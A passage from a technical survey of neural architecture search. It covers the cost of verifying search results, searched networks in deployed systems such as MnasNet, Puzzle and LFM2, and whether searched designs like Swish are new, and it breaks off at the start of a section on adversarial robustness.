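The CFDN search trained 63 candidates, which gives a scale for judging how much computation better evidence would take. Based on the reported model sizes and token counts, training GDN2 once at 1.3 billion weights takes roughly as much computation as 47 candidate runs. The table measures computation in units of one candidate run at 150 million weights.

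| Fault | Remedy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One design uses more computation | Give every design the same total computation and report training time | No extra runs |
| The winner or the baseline had an unusual run | Retrain both with eight new seeds | 16 runs |
| The design suits the search's own test questions | Test the finalists once on sealed data | Evaluation only |
| Information leaks from later tokens | Run a causality test before training and on the finished network | A few short evaluations |
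| The ranking changes with size | Train the winner and the baseline once at 1.3 billion weights | About 94 runs |
| The report omits failures or records the wrong code | Release every candidate with its code, seed and scores | Storage and documentation |

Retesting on new seeds takes about a quarter as much compute as the search itself. It should come before testing larger networks, because it can expose a false winner before a large run. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) automates this step by measuring seed noise first and crediting a gain only after retests on new seeds.

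The sealed test is not enough without the causality test, because a layer with access to the next token will get a low loss on any text the model processes all at once, including text that nobody has used before.

Confirming the result at a larger size takes by far the most compute of any step. Training the winner and the baseline at 1.3 billion weights, with three seeds each, would take as much compute as 282 runs at the search's size, or about four and a half times the whole search. An intermediate size would take much less. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the network, tripling the size to 450 million weights multiplies the compute per run by about nine, so three seeds for each of the two designs would take as much as 54 runs. This would show whether the winner still beats the baseline. To find out whether the search ranked its candidates correctly, researchers would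 also have to train some designs from the middle of the ranking.

Releasing all candidates takes little effort, and it lets others count the attempts, estimate the selection effect and look for leaks that the original team missed. ASI-Arch's developers released the 105 designs they considered successful, out of 1,773 experiments, while Prime Intellect published the full traces of its runs. The released code should be the code that ran. O'Reilly describes a 40-run autoresearch session in which a program that tidies code kept changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent had saved the file. The resulting scores were real, but for training settings the agent had not chosen.

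## Searched architectures in systems that people use

Companies have released searched networks for phones, graphics cards and data centres. These networks have to be accurate and stay within a limit on time, memory or cost, so the searches usually optimize accuracy and resource use together.

### Image networks for phones

The number of arithmetic operations in a network is a poor guide to its speed. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, compared NASNet with MobileNet, a network designed by people. The two need about the same number of operations per image, but on a phone NASNet took 183 milliseconds and MobileNet 113. Tan and colleagues therefore timed every candidate on a real phone. Their controller, which learned by reinforcement as in Zoph and Le's work, looked for the network $m$ with the highest value of

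$$\text{ACC}(m)\times\left(\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right)^{w}$$

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is the measured time per image (latency), $T$ is the target time, and $w$ is -0.07. With this exponent, doubling the time lowers the score by about 5%. Tan and colleagues chose it because doubling a network's running time typically raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Suppose the target is 80 milliseconds and one network reaches 75% in exactly that time, for a score of 0.750. A network with 76% accuracy would score 0.754 if it took 90 milliseconds and 0.748 if it took 100, so the search would accept the first delay but not the second. The main MnasNet model reached 75.2% on ImageNet in 78 milliseconds, compared with 74.0% for NASNet.

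In *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), Howard, Sandler and colleagues started from the MnasNet design, used a second program to trim each layer, and then improved the result by hand. They rearranged the last layers, which saved 7 milliseconds, or 11% of the running time, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also used a fast approximation of Swish, an activation function from an earlier search.

Human decisions account for even more of *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). An architecture search produced only the smallest network in the family, B0, which Tan and Le enlarged with a fixed rule to make the others. Each step multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width and resolution, so a step multiplies it by $1.2\times1.1^2\times1.15^2$, or about 1.9. A small grid search set the three numbers, but people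 chose the form of the rule. B0 reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet and the largest version, B7, reached 84.3%, so more than 7 points came after the architecture search had ended. Much of that gain comes from size. When Tan and Le enlarged B0 to between four and five times its computation, increasing only one dimension raised accuracy to at most 79.1%, while increasing all three raised it to 81.1%.

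### Older networks with newer training recipes

EfficientNet's published lead over older networks also depended on the older networks' training. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only its training, and to 83.4% by also making two small changes to its architecture. Their enlarged ResNets were about as accurate as EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. The team worked largely at Google and included Zoph, so this test came from colleagues of EfficientNet's creators. The EfficientNet search had counted operations instead of measuring time, which helps explain why its networks were slower than their operation counts suggested.

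Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), who did not work on EfficientNet, reported in *ResNet strikes back* that a plain 50-layer ResNet reached 80.4% accuracy with a modern training recipe. This moved it ahead of EfficientNet-B1, for which Tan and Le had published 79.1% using an older recipe. But the ResNet needs about six times as many operations, so EfficientNet kept its advantage in accuracy per operation.

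### Puzzle: replacing the layers of a trained language model

Training a large language model from scratch costs too much to repeat for many candidates. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, instead started with a trained model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and looked for cheaper substitutes for its parts. The model has 80 layers. Each contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes every position separately. The method has five steps:

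1. **List the substitutes.** The attention part can keep its eight sets of keys and values, use four, two or one, become a single linear layer, or disappear. The feed-forward part can keep its full width, shrink to one of six smaller widths, become linear, or disappear. This gives $6\times9=54$ combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ possible models.
2. **Train each substitute to imitate the original.** A substitute receives the same input as the part it replaces and learns to produce the same output. Because the program trains attention and feed-forward substitutes separately, 11 of them per layer need training, or 880 in all, instead of thousands of combinations. Training uses about a billion tokens.
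3. **Score each substitute.** The program puts one substitute into the otherwise unchanged model and measures how much the probabilities for the next token change.
4. **Choose a combination.** A solver looks for the smallest total change within the limits on speed and memory.
5. **Train the assembled model.** The new model learns to imitate the original as a whole, a procedure called distillation. This took 45 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Llama.

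The fourth step is an integer program, meaning an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if layer $i$ uses option $j$ and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the solver has to

$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_{i,j}s_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,j}t_{ij}x_{ij}\le T,\quad\sum_{i,j}\left(m_{ij}+b\,k_{ij}\right)x_{ij}\le M,\quad\sum_j x_{ij}=1$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the change from the third step, and $t_{ij}$ is the option's measured running time. The option's weights take up memory $m_{ij}$, and its stored keys and values take up $k_{ij}$ for each of the $b$ texts that the model processes at once. The last condition makes every layer use exactly one option.

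Suppose a model has two layers that take 10 milliseconds each, and the whole model must run in 10 milliseconds. Halving a layer's width halves its time. Halving the first layer changes the output by 0.02, and deleting it changes the output by 0.03. For the second layer, the changes are 0.04 if it is halved and 0.30 if it is deleted. Halving both layers gives a total change of 0.06, but deleting the first and keeping the second gives only 0.03, so the solver picks the second design. For a model with 80 layers, the solver finds a good solution in seconds.

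The result, Nemotron-51B, processes 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens per second on each GPU as Llama and keeps 98.4% of Llama's accuracy on average. The solver left most of the middle layers intact and reduced the computation in the early and late ones. NVIDIA also used Puzzle to make Nemotron-49B and Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion weights and began as a Llama model with 405 billion.

### How much the choice of blocks contributed

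Bercovich and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the blocks, comparing models that run at similar speeds. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. The original Llama scores 81.66%.

| Selection method | Distillation of the whole model | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | none | 78.39% |
| Integer program, but parts can only stay or disappear | none | 75.40% |
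| One layer at a time (greedy) | none | 70.74% |
| Largest blocks that fit | none | 23.12% |
| Integer program | 10 billion tokens | 79.70% |
| Random choice of trained blocks | 10 billion tokens | 66.02% |

The search beat a random choice by almost 14 points, far more than the typical gains in the DARTS space, because many of the possible block combinations are poor. But the table lists only one random result. The inherited weights matter even more than the choice of blocks. When Bercovich and colleagues trained Llama's architecture from random weights on the same 10 billion tokens, it scored 23.42%, no better than guessing.

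Puzzle also assumes that the effects of separate substitutions add up, although changing one layer alters the input of all later layers. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, therefore shrank a newer model, Nemotron-3-Super, in three rounds, with some distillation and new scores after each. Nemotron-3-Super is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain hundreds of small feed-forward networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. The search chose the width of the experts in each layer and how many to use per token, between 4 and 18 instead of the original 22. Total weights fell from 120.7 to 75.3 billion, and average accuracy fell from 71.93% to 70.74%.

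When each user received 100 tokens per second, the smaller model produced 2.03 times as many tokens in total for long answers and 1.6 times as many for long inputs. The model from three rounds averaged only 0.57 points more on ten tests than the one from a single round, and this gap could be due to chance because there was only one model of each kind.

### Uneven layers against uniform ones

A model with different layer sizes is more complicated to run than a uniform one, so it needs to perform better to justify the complication. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model for three uses. Its search adjusts the layer sizes by gradient descent, as DARTS does, and penalizes models whose predicted time or memory exceeds the budget. It also penalizes models that are smaller than the budget allows, because they leave capacity unused. The uniform models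 came from a separate search with the same budgets, and both models in each final pair received the same distillation.

| Use and GPU | Main limits | Uneven layers | Uniform layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game character, RTX 5070 | 750 milliseconds, 4 GiB | 26.67% | 20.10% |
| Coding assistant, RTX 5080 | 11.5 seconds, 13.96 GiB | 68.90% | 66.55% |
| Data centre, H100 | 7,330 tokens per second per GPU | 67.86% | 67.29% |

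(The last two columns give average accuracy on eight tests.)

The gain of 6.57 points for the game character reflects both uneven sizes and the search's freedom to delete whole layers, which the uniform models had to keep. The data centre comparison better isolates the effect of uneven layers, because both searches chose the same overall width and differed only in whether the experts varied between layers. That variation added about half a point. Uneven layers seem to help most when the budget is tight.

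Liang and colleagues also cut a 120-billion-weight model to 74 billion, but did not train a uniform model for comparison because of the cost. This appears to be the model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), since the scores, hardware and training time match. The search lowered the average score on nine tests from 57.58 to 54.74. NVIDIA then trained the model further and stored most of its weights in about two bits each, which shrank it from 148 to 22.1 gigabytes so that it fits on a personal computer. The score of 54.74 was measured before these steps, so it does not describe the compressed version that people run at home.

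### Jet-Nemotron: which attention layers to keep

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, also began with a trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but searched only its attention layers and froze the feed-forward weights. They first trained a supernet in which every layer could use standard or linear attention, and searched it for the best places to keep standard attention. Two standard-attention layers were enough for retrieval. They then compared existing kinds of linear attention and picked Gated DeltaNet. Next, they designed a variant by hand, JetBlock, whose convolution filters change with the input. Finally, they tried nine combinations of key size, value size and number of heads.

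The table shows what the last two steps added, in percent accuracy.

| Linear attention | MMLU | Mathematics | Retrieval | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| JetBlock | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 58.5 |
| JetBlock with searched sizes | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 | 59.5 |

The new block gained 0.4 points on average, and adjusting its sizes gained another 1.35. The nine combinations had between 1.62 and 1.98 billion weights but ran at nearly the same speed, because speed depended mainly on the cache, the memory that holds keys and values. The search could therefore add weights with almost no loss of speed.

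The finished 2-billion-weight Jet-Nemotron model produces 47 times as many tokens per second as Qwen3-1.7B on texts of 64,000 tokens, and its cache is about 47 times smaller. Most of this speed comes from linear attention, which was already known. RWKV7, a purely linear model designed by people, is slightly faster but scores 41.0% on MMLU, compared with 60.8% for Jet-Nemotron. The search contributed by removing most of the standard attention while preserving accuracy.

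In 2026, *DASH* reported that its models retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models did. The comparison doesn't show how much its search method contributed, because finished models can also differ in their starting weights and training.

### LFM2: timing every candidate on a phone

Liquid AI designs language models for phones and laptops. According to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), an earlier search at the company used perplexity and cache size as proxy scores, but these did not reliably predict performance on real tasks or speed on real devices. For LFM2, the company tested candidates on more than 50 tasks and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor. The company reports that this change mattered much more than the details of the search space or search strategy.

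The search could choose among standard attention, several kinds of linear attention, other recurrent layers and short convolutions. It repeatedly settled on a simple mixture of short convolutions and a few attention layers. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, 10 of the 16 layers are convolutions and 6 use attention. A convolution layer computes

$$o=W\left(C\odot\text{conv}_3\left(B\odot\tilde h\right)\right)$$

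where the layer derives $B$, $C$ and $\tilde h$ from its input, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\text{conv}_3$ combines three neighbouring positions, and $W$ is a final linear layer. $B$ and $C$ act as gates that let each value through to a greater or lesser degree.

Adding linear attention or other recurrent layers did not improve quality within the same limits and usually made the model slower or larger. This negative result is less useful than it could be because Liquid AI's account of the search gives no scores for the rejected designs, so outsiders can't check how close those designs came to the chosen one.

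The 1.2-billion-weight LFM2 is fast for its size, but not the fastest. On a newer Samsung phone, after an input of 4,000 tokens, it generates 55.5 tokens per second, compared with 37.8 for Llama-3.2-1B and 26.9 for Qwen3-1.7B. Gemma-3-1B, which is slightly smaller and did not come from this search, generates 67.1.

To improve on LFM2, Liquid AI increased the training text from 10 to 28 trillion tokens and expanded reinforcement learning for LFM2.5, released in January 2026. The reasoning model in this series still combines attention with convolutions (*Faster Reasoning at the Edge*). In February, Liquid AI presented a 24-billion-weight model as a larger version of the LFM2 architecture, and a 2.6-billion-weight model followed in August (Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026)).

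### What a release can prove

In all of these systems, people supplied the parts, and the search mainly decided how many of each to use, how large to make them and where to put them. JetBlock was a new part, but people designed it. The software that runs the models also limits how the parts can be arranged. NVIDIA had to change its program for running language models before Nemotron-51B could use different numbers of keys and values in different layers. In the 2026 Puzzle model, the recurrent layers all had to shrink by the same amount because such programs did not yet support layers of different sizes.

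A public release is good evidence that a design works outside a small benchmark. Other people can run it, measure its speed and find its weaknesses, and a company that builds several generations on the same design has probably found it worth maintaining. Real use also requires abilities that a search may not have measured. For example, Nemotron-51B lost accuracy on texts longer than 64,000 tokens, and NVIDIA trained the model's successor on another 10 billion tokens of long texts.

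A released model's popularity doesn't show how much the search contributed, because no company also releases a randomly chosen architecture with the same training and support. People may choose a model because it is free, runs on hardware they already own or was trained on better data. The controlled comparisons for Puzzle and AutoCompress are stronger evidence of how much search contributes than download counts.

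The public record is also selective. Companies have little reason to publish failed searches, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts preceded each success. The leading laboratories keep the architectures of most of their strongest models secret. Search may have shaped some of those models, or their developers may have tried it and gone back to designing by hand.

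## In what sense a searched architecture is new

A search can return an arrangement of parts that nobody has built before, even if every idea in it is already known. Deciding whether the result is new requires a criterion for when two architectures are the same.

### Four tests of sameness

Two networks can have the same code, the same graph, the same set of functions that they can compute, or the same behaviour after training. These tests can disagree even for tiny networks. Network P multiplies each of its two inputs by one weight and adds the results. Network Q multiplies each input by two weights in a row before adding:

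$$P(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad Q(x)=u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2$$

P and Q have different code and different graphs, because Q has two extra multiplications. But they can compute exactly the same functions, since any number can be written as a product of two numbers.

Both networks then train on a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and the correct output 1. If P's weights start at 0.0001 and Q's at 0.01, the networks begin by computing the same function. Gradient descent with small steps takes P's weights to about 0.40 and 0.20, and Q's two products to about 0.50 and 0.01. Both networks now give the right answer on the training example, but for the new inputs 0 and 1, P outputs 0.20 and Q outputs 0.01. Each of Q's weights changes at a rate proportional to its partner, so the larger product grows faster, and the training error is nearly gone before the smaller one has grown much.

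| Pair of networks | Same code | Same graph | Same functions | Same after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network and a copy with renamed variables | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Identity then convolution; convolution then identity | no | no | yes | yes |
| P and Q | no | no | yes | no |
| A long program with and without one ReLU | almost | no | usually no | usually no |

(The last column assumes the same training recipe and matching initial weights.)

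Which test a system uses affects how many new designs it reports. The developers of NAS-Bench-101 compared graphs, for example, while Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, compared text. Their program cuts the code of each network into overlapping runs of ten tokens and computes

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two programs. If $J$ exceeds about 0.9, the program rejects the newer network as a near-duplicate.

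Suppose a program has 1,000 different runs. Renaming a variable at six widely separated places changes 60 of them, so the two versions share 940 of their 1,060 distinct runs. $J$ is then 0.89, and the renamed copy counts as new. Deleting one ReLU changes only about a dozen runs, so $J$ stays near 0.98 and the altered network counts as a duplicate. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can make both kinds of mistake.

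### What an architecture contains without its weights

P and Q suggest that an architecture defines a set of possible functions and makes some of them easier to reach than others. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, took this idea to an extreme by searching for architectures that work without any weight training.

Their search grows networks as NEAT does, but it can also change a node's activation function, including to unusual ones such as the sine and the bell-shaped Gaussian. Unlike in NEAT, all connections in a network share one weight. The program tests each network with the shared weight set to -2, -1, -0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. It ranks networks by their average reward and usually also by how few connections they have.

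The table compares the best networks from this search with standard hand-designed ones on three simulated control tasks. Each figure is the average reward over 100 trials.

| Task | Network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Separately trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| | hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
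| Walk on two legs | searched | -46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| | hand-designed | -129 | -107 | -35 | 347 |
| Drive a racing car | searched | -69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| | hand-designed | -82 | -85 | -37 | 906 |

With one shared weight, the searched networks behave sensibly, though not optimally, while the hand-designed ones are useless until trained. The pole network is small enough to understand. Some of its nodes reverse the sign of the cart's position, so the cart is always pushed back towards the centre. A Gaussian node responds most strongly when the pole is not rotating, which starts the swing. This works across a wide range of weights because it depends on relationships between signals, not on exact strengths.

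The searched networks depend on their weights having consistent signs, and they fail when every connection gets its own random weight. Gaier and Ha first tried to search with separate random weights and briefly thought they had succeeded, but a bug had given all the connections the same random value. The search also had to test several weight values, because a network found using a single value, such as 0.7, failed completely at 0.6.

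On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the searched network reached 91.9% accuracy when all its connections shared the single best weight value. A linear classifier with thousands of trained weights reaches 91.6%, and a small convolutional network reaches 99.3%. The search scored candidate networks on labelled training images, so the final network learned from data, but that information is stored in its connections and activation functions instead of its weights.

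*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a way to find subnetworks that perform well inside a standard network without training its weights. The method freezes the network's random weights, learns a score for each connection, and keeps only the connections with the highest scores. Each subnetwork it finds depends on the particular random weights it started with. The distinction between choosing an architecture and training one is therefore partly a matter of convention.

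As Gaier and Ha point out, an ordinary architecture search looks for networks that train well, and nobody expects them to solve a task before training. An architecture found this way can be new in how it affects what training finds.

### Combining, exploring and changing the space

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as a composer might within a musical style. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that were impossible before. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history.

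Cell search is exploratory, because it can't leave the space that people have set. Most of its cells are also combinations of familiar parts. A grammar allows much more. The one in einspace, for example, can assemble attention from smaller pieces. But even when a grammar defines an infinite space, the search can't add a rule or an operation to it.

Code-writing agents are harder to classify because their search space can be defined in different ways. It seems more useful to define it as the designs a searcher would realistically have considered than as every program that runs, since under the broader definition both agents and human programmers only explore the space and never change it. In AgentNAS, for instance, a language model wrote the modules that an evolutionary search then combined. The language model therefore created a new space for the evolutionary search, whether or not any module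 contained a new idea.

Leaving a predefined search space can improve results. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMasTool, a search that modifies a network by changing, inserting or replacing modules. It used NAS-Bench-201's training procedure and kept networks within that benchmark's maximum size. The best cell in the benchmark reaches 73.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while LLMasTool averaged 76.52% after trying 100 networks and reached 77.83% after 500. People had still designed the modules it drew on, 1,422 of which a program had extracted from four public code libraries. On a different image task, restricting the search to basic modules and those of its starting network lowered accuracy from 40.78% to 33.21%.

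### Swish, a rediscovered activation function

Activation functions are a good test case because they are short enough to compare exactly. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidates from units of the form

$$b\left(u_1(x),u_2(x)\right)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ each transform one number and $b$ combines the results. Their lists had 25 functions for $u_1$ and $u_2$, such as $x^2$, the sine and the sigmoid, and ten for $b$, such as addition and multiplication. One unit therefore allows up to $25\times25\times10=6{,}250$ formulas. The program tried every candidate in small spaces and used a controller like Zoph and Le's for chains of units, which allow around $10^{12}$. It scored each candidate by putting it in place of ReLU in a 20-layer ResNet, training the network briefly on CIFAR-10 and measuring validation accuracy.

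The researchers then tested eight of the best functions in three larger networks. Two of the eight did badly there, and the most promising was Swish:

$$f(x)=x\,\sigma(\beta x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ is either fixed or learned. For large positive inputs Swish is close to $x$, and for large negative inputs it is close to zero, like ReLU. In between it is smooth and dips slightly below zero. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a small NASNet and by 0.6 in Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger hand-designed network. Swish did better than ReLU in all nine types of model in the comparison.

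People had already included the gate $\sigma(x_1)\,x_2$ among the ten functions for $b$, so the search only had to choose $\beta x$ and $x$ as its inputs. With $\beta=1$, the resulting function, Swish, is the same as the SiLU, which *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had introduced months earlier, based on work with an older kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine.

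An even older close relative of Swish is $x\,\Phi(x)$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The current version of their paper approximates this function by $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, which is Swish with $\beta$ fixed at 1.702.

Ramachandran and colleagues state that Swish with $\beta=1$ is the same function as the SiLU. Swish added a learned $\beta$, which helped in some models but not in their CIFAR-10 tests. There, the 164-layer ResNet reached 94.7% with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and 94.5% with a learned $\beta$, and the other two networks scored the same either way. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, whereas *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) calls it the adaptive variant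 of the SiLU. Both descriptions are correct. In Boden's terms, the basic function was new to the program but not historically new.

The search still produced useful new knowledge, even though the function it found already existed. The SiLU's inventors had proposed it for reinforcement learning, and Tetris was among the first tests. Ramachandran and colleagues showed that this little-known function deserved wider use because it also worked in large networks for image recognition and translation.

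### Rediscovery from school arithmetic

The Swish search had the sigmoid and a gate among its building blocks. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove such hints in *AutoML-Zero*. Their search builds a whole learning algorithm from 65 basic mathematical operations, most of them taught by the end of high school. The list excludes derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

Each candidate has three parts. "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" computes an answer from an example, and "Learn" changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. All three parts start empty. The search uses regularized evolution, with mutations that insert, remove or change instructions. Good algorithms can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$ even for a trivial task, so random search makes too little progress. The program tests candidates on very small tasks and can get through up to 10,000 per second on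 one processor core.

The program also needs to recognize duplicates, which it does by comparing how algorithms behave. It runs each algorithm for ten training steps and ten validation steps on fixed examples, then turns the rounded predictions into a short fingerprint. It treats two algorithms with the same fingerprint as duplicates, however different their code is. This made the search four times faster. The check would separate P from Q if their predictions had diverged enough after ten steps.

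The evolutionary search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. Neural networks had also generated the correct answers in that experiment, so this kind of solution suited the task. On tasks made from CIFAR-10 images, the search also found several techniques that people already used, including normalized gradients and averaging the weights over time. It found something like dropout, which randomly blanks out values to reduce overfitting, when there was little training data, and a learning rate that falls over time when training had to be fast.

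Researchers had already described all of these techniques, but the program had no access to their papers. Its rediscovery of these techniques is evidence that they are good solutions to common problems and not just habits of the field. The search still relied on people for the division into three parts and the loop that trains before it tests.

### Whether language models copy or depart from known designs

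Rediscovery by a language model is much weaker evidence, because the model's training data probably included a description of the design. Khalid and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 22 rounds on its own best networks, adding only those that passed their text filter. The system produced 455 networks that counted as new, compared with only 220 distinct ones without the filter, so the filter increased the variety of the code.

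One of the 455 networks has shortcuts like those of a ResNet. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the model rederived this pattern instead of copying it. Their filter compared the network with a particular collection of programs, not with everything the model had read. Copying seems more likely to me only if we also consider material outside that collection.

The network's details suggest that it was recalled from memory. Its three stages have three, four and six blocks, like the first three stages of two well-known ResNets, and the line of code that adds the shortcut also appears in PyTorch's standard ResNet.

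Xu and colleagues tried to trace the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs directly. They asked a language model to classify the origin of each component:

| Origin of the idea | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Library of published research | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Analysis of earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model's own idea | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs relied more on experimental results and less on original ideas. They also used a narrower set of components, mainly gates and convolutions, and rarely exotic ones such as physics-inspired mechanisms. Xu and colleagues consider this desirable in such a specialized field.

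The percentages are rough, because they depend on another language model's judgement. The library held about 150 entries from roughly 100 papers, so an idea the model had learned from another paper could count as original, while a new idea prompted by an earlier experiment would count as experience. The lower share of original ideas among the best designs doesn't show that such ideas are bad. Untested ideas may fail more often and still produce an occasional large advance, and short training runs may understate how well an unfamiliar mechanism works.

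Yoshimura and colleagues tested whether a language model's preferences help a search. In one experiment, their search program, LLMasTool, could only replace modules, and it scored 100 networks after one epoch of training on images from 100 classes. When the language model chose which module to replace and picked the replacement from eight randomly drawn modules, the best network reached 29.98% accuracy. When the program made both choices at random, the best network reached 35.58%. Most of the gain came from randomly choosing which module to replace. They conclude that language models return to familiar patterns, which limits the search.

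Larger models did not do better. The full system reached 41.26% with a model of 4 billion weights, 40.78% with 8 billion and 39.97% with 32 billion. Yoshimura and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorize known designs more accurately, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A searched architecture can also depart from human habits because of the examples given to the model that designs it. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) used a language model to change only the widths of a network's layers. The model settled on widths that people rarely use. Its best network reached 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after one epoch, compared with 25.0% for the best network in the initial population, but only 20 of its 220 candidates were valid. The unusual widths may partly reflect the 1,129 networks used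 to prepare the model, whose widths a program had changed at random within a range from 4 to 1,025.

### Recombination and the value of a principle

Searched designs deserve credit even though they recombine known parts, since people invent in the same way. For example, Gated DeltaNet combines a gate for forgetting with the delta rule, and researchers treat it as a real advance. Gaier and Ha argue, however, that the discovery of convolution as a new building block, rather than a rearrangement of older parts, made convolutional networks possible. They therefore want searches to look for new building blocks as well as new arrangements.

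A person who combines two ideas usually also has a reason for expecting the combination to work. That reason suggests when the design should fail and what to try next. A score gives no such guidance, although someone may find a reason later. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) does this for Swish and its relatives. It treats an activation function as a gate with a random threshold, so that the average output is

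$$a_F(z)=z\,F(z)$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that the input $z$ clears the threshold. A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU, a normally distributed one gives GELU, and a logistic one gives the SiLU. With the logistic threshold, an input of 1 passes 73% of the time, so the average output is 0.73. A uniformly distributed threshold between -3 and 3 gives hard swish, the fast approximation used in MobileNetV3. The search found one member of this family, while the principle generates the others and shows how they are related. It doesn't show which of them will train best.

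Some recent systems make agents state a principle in advance. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, which starts from a research direction instead of a working network. Every design tests a stated hypothesis about why some mechanism should help. Each hypothesis starts with a confidence of 0.5, which rises or falls with the results. Stronger evidence changes the confidence more, and the changes get smaller as it approaches 0 or 1. In one line of designs, the first network scored 18.91% on CIFAR-10 and the last scored 94.11%.

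Koo and colleagues report that the confidence scores became better predictors as evidence accumulated, and that principles learned in one line of designs also helped in others. These findings are more informative than a list of winning networks. But language models rate how strongly each result supports a hypothesis, and a new design may differ from its parent in several ways at once, so the stated reason for its performance may not be the real one.

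A principle is more trustworthy when it predicts results in cases that weren't used to form it. Xu and colleagues tested ASI-Arch's rules about gating and routing on other model families, and the rules clearly held only in GLA, a close relative of DeltaNet.

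## Robustness and security experiments on searched architectures

Almost all the searches described so far scored their candidates on ordinary data. Such scores don't show how a network behaves when someone deliberately alters its input, or whether its code contains behaviour that ordinary inputs never trigger.

### Small changes that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. With images, the attacker usually limits the change to each colour value. If $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, the limit is

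$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

A common choice is $\epsilon=8/255$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8, a difference people hardly notice.

Such small changes can matter because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a linear network scales them to the range from 0 to 1 and gives each a weight of 0.01 or -0.01. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the network's output by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the output by less than 0.02.

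An attacker who knows the network can find the harmful direction from the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, computes a new gradient after each, and pulls back any value that has passed the limit. AutoPGD also adjusts its own step size. Other attacks need no gradients and only send the network queries.

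Common corruptions, such as noise and blur, involve no attacker. The usual corruption benchmark for CIFAR-10 applies 15 kinds at five levels of severity.

### Searched networks against hand-designed ones

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared five hand-designed networks with at least four searched ones on each of four image datasets. None of the networks had been trained to resist attacks. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results with $\epsilon=8/255$.

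| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
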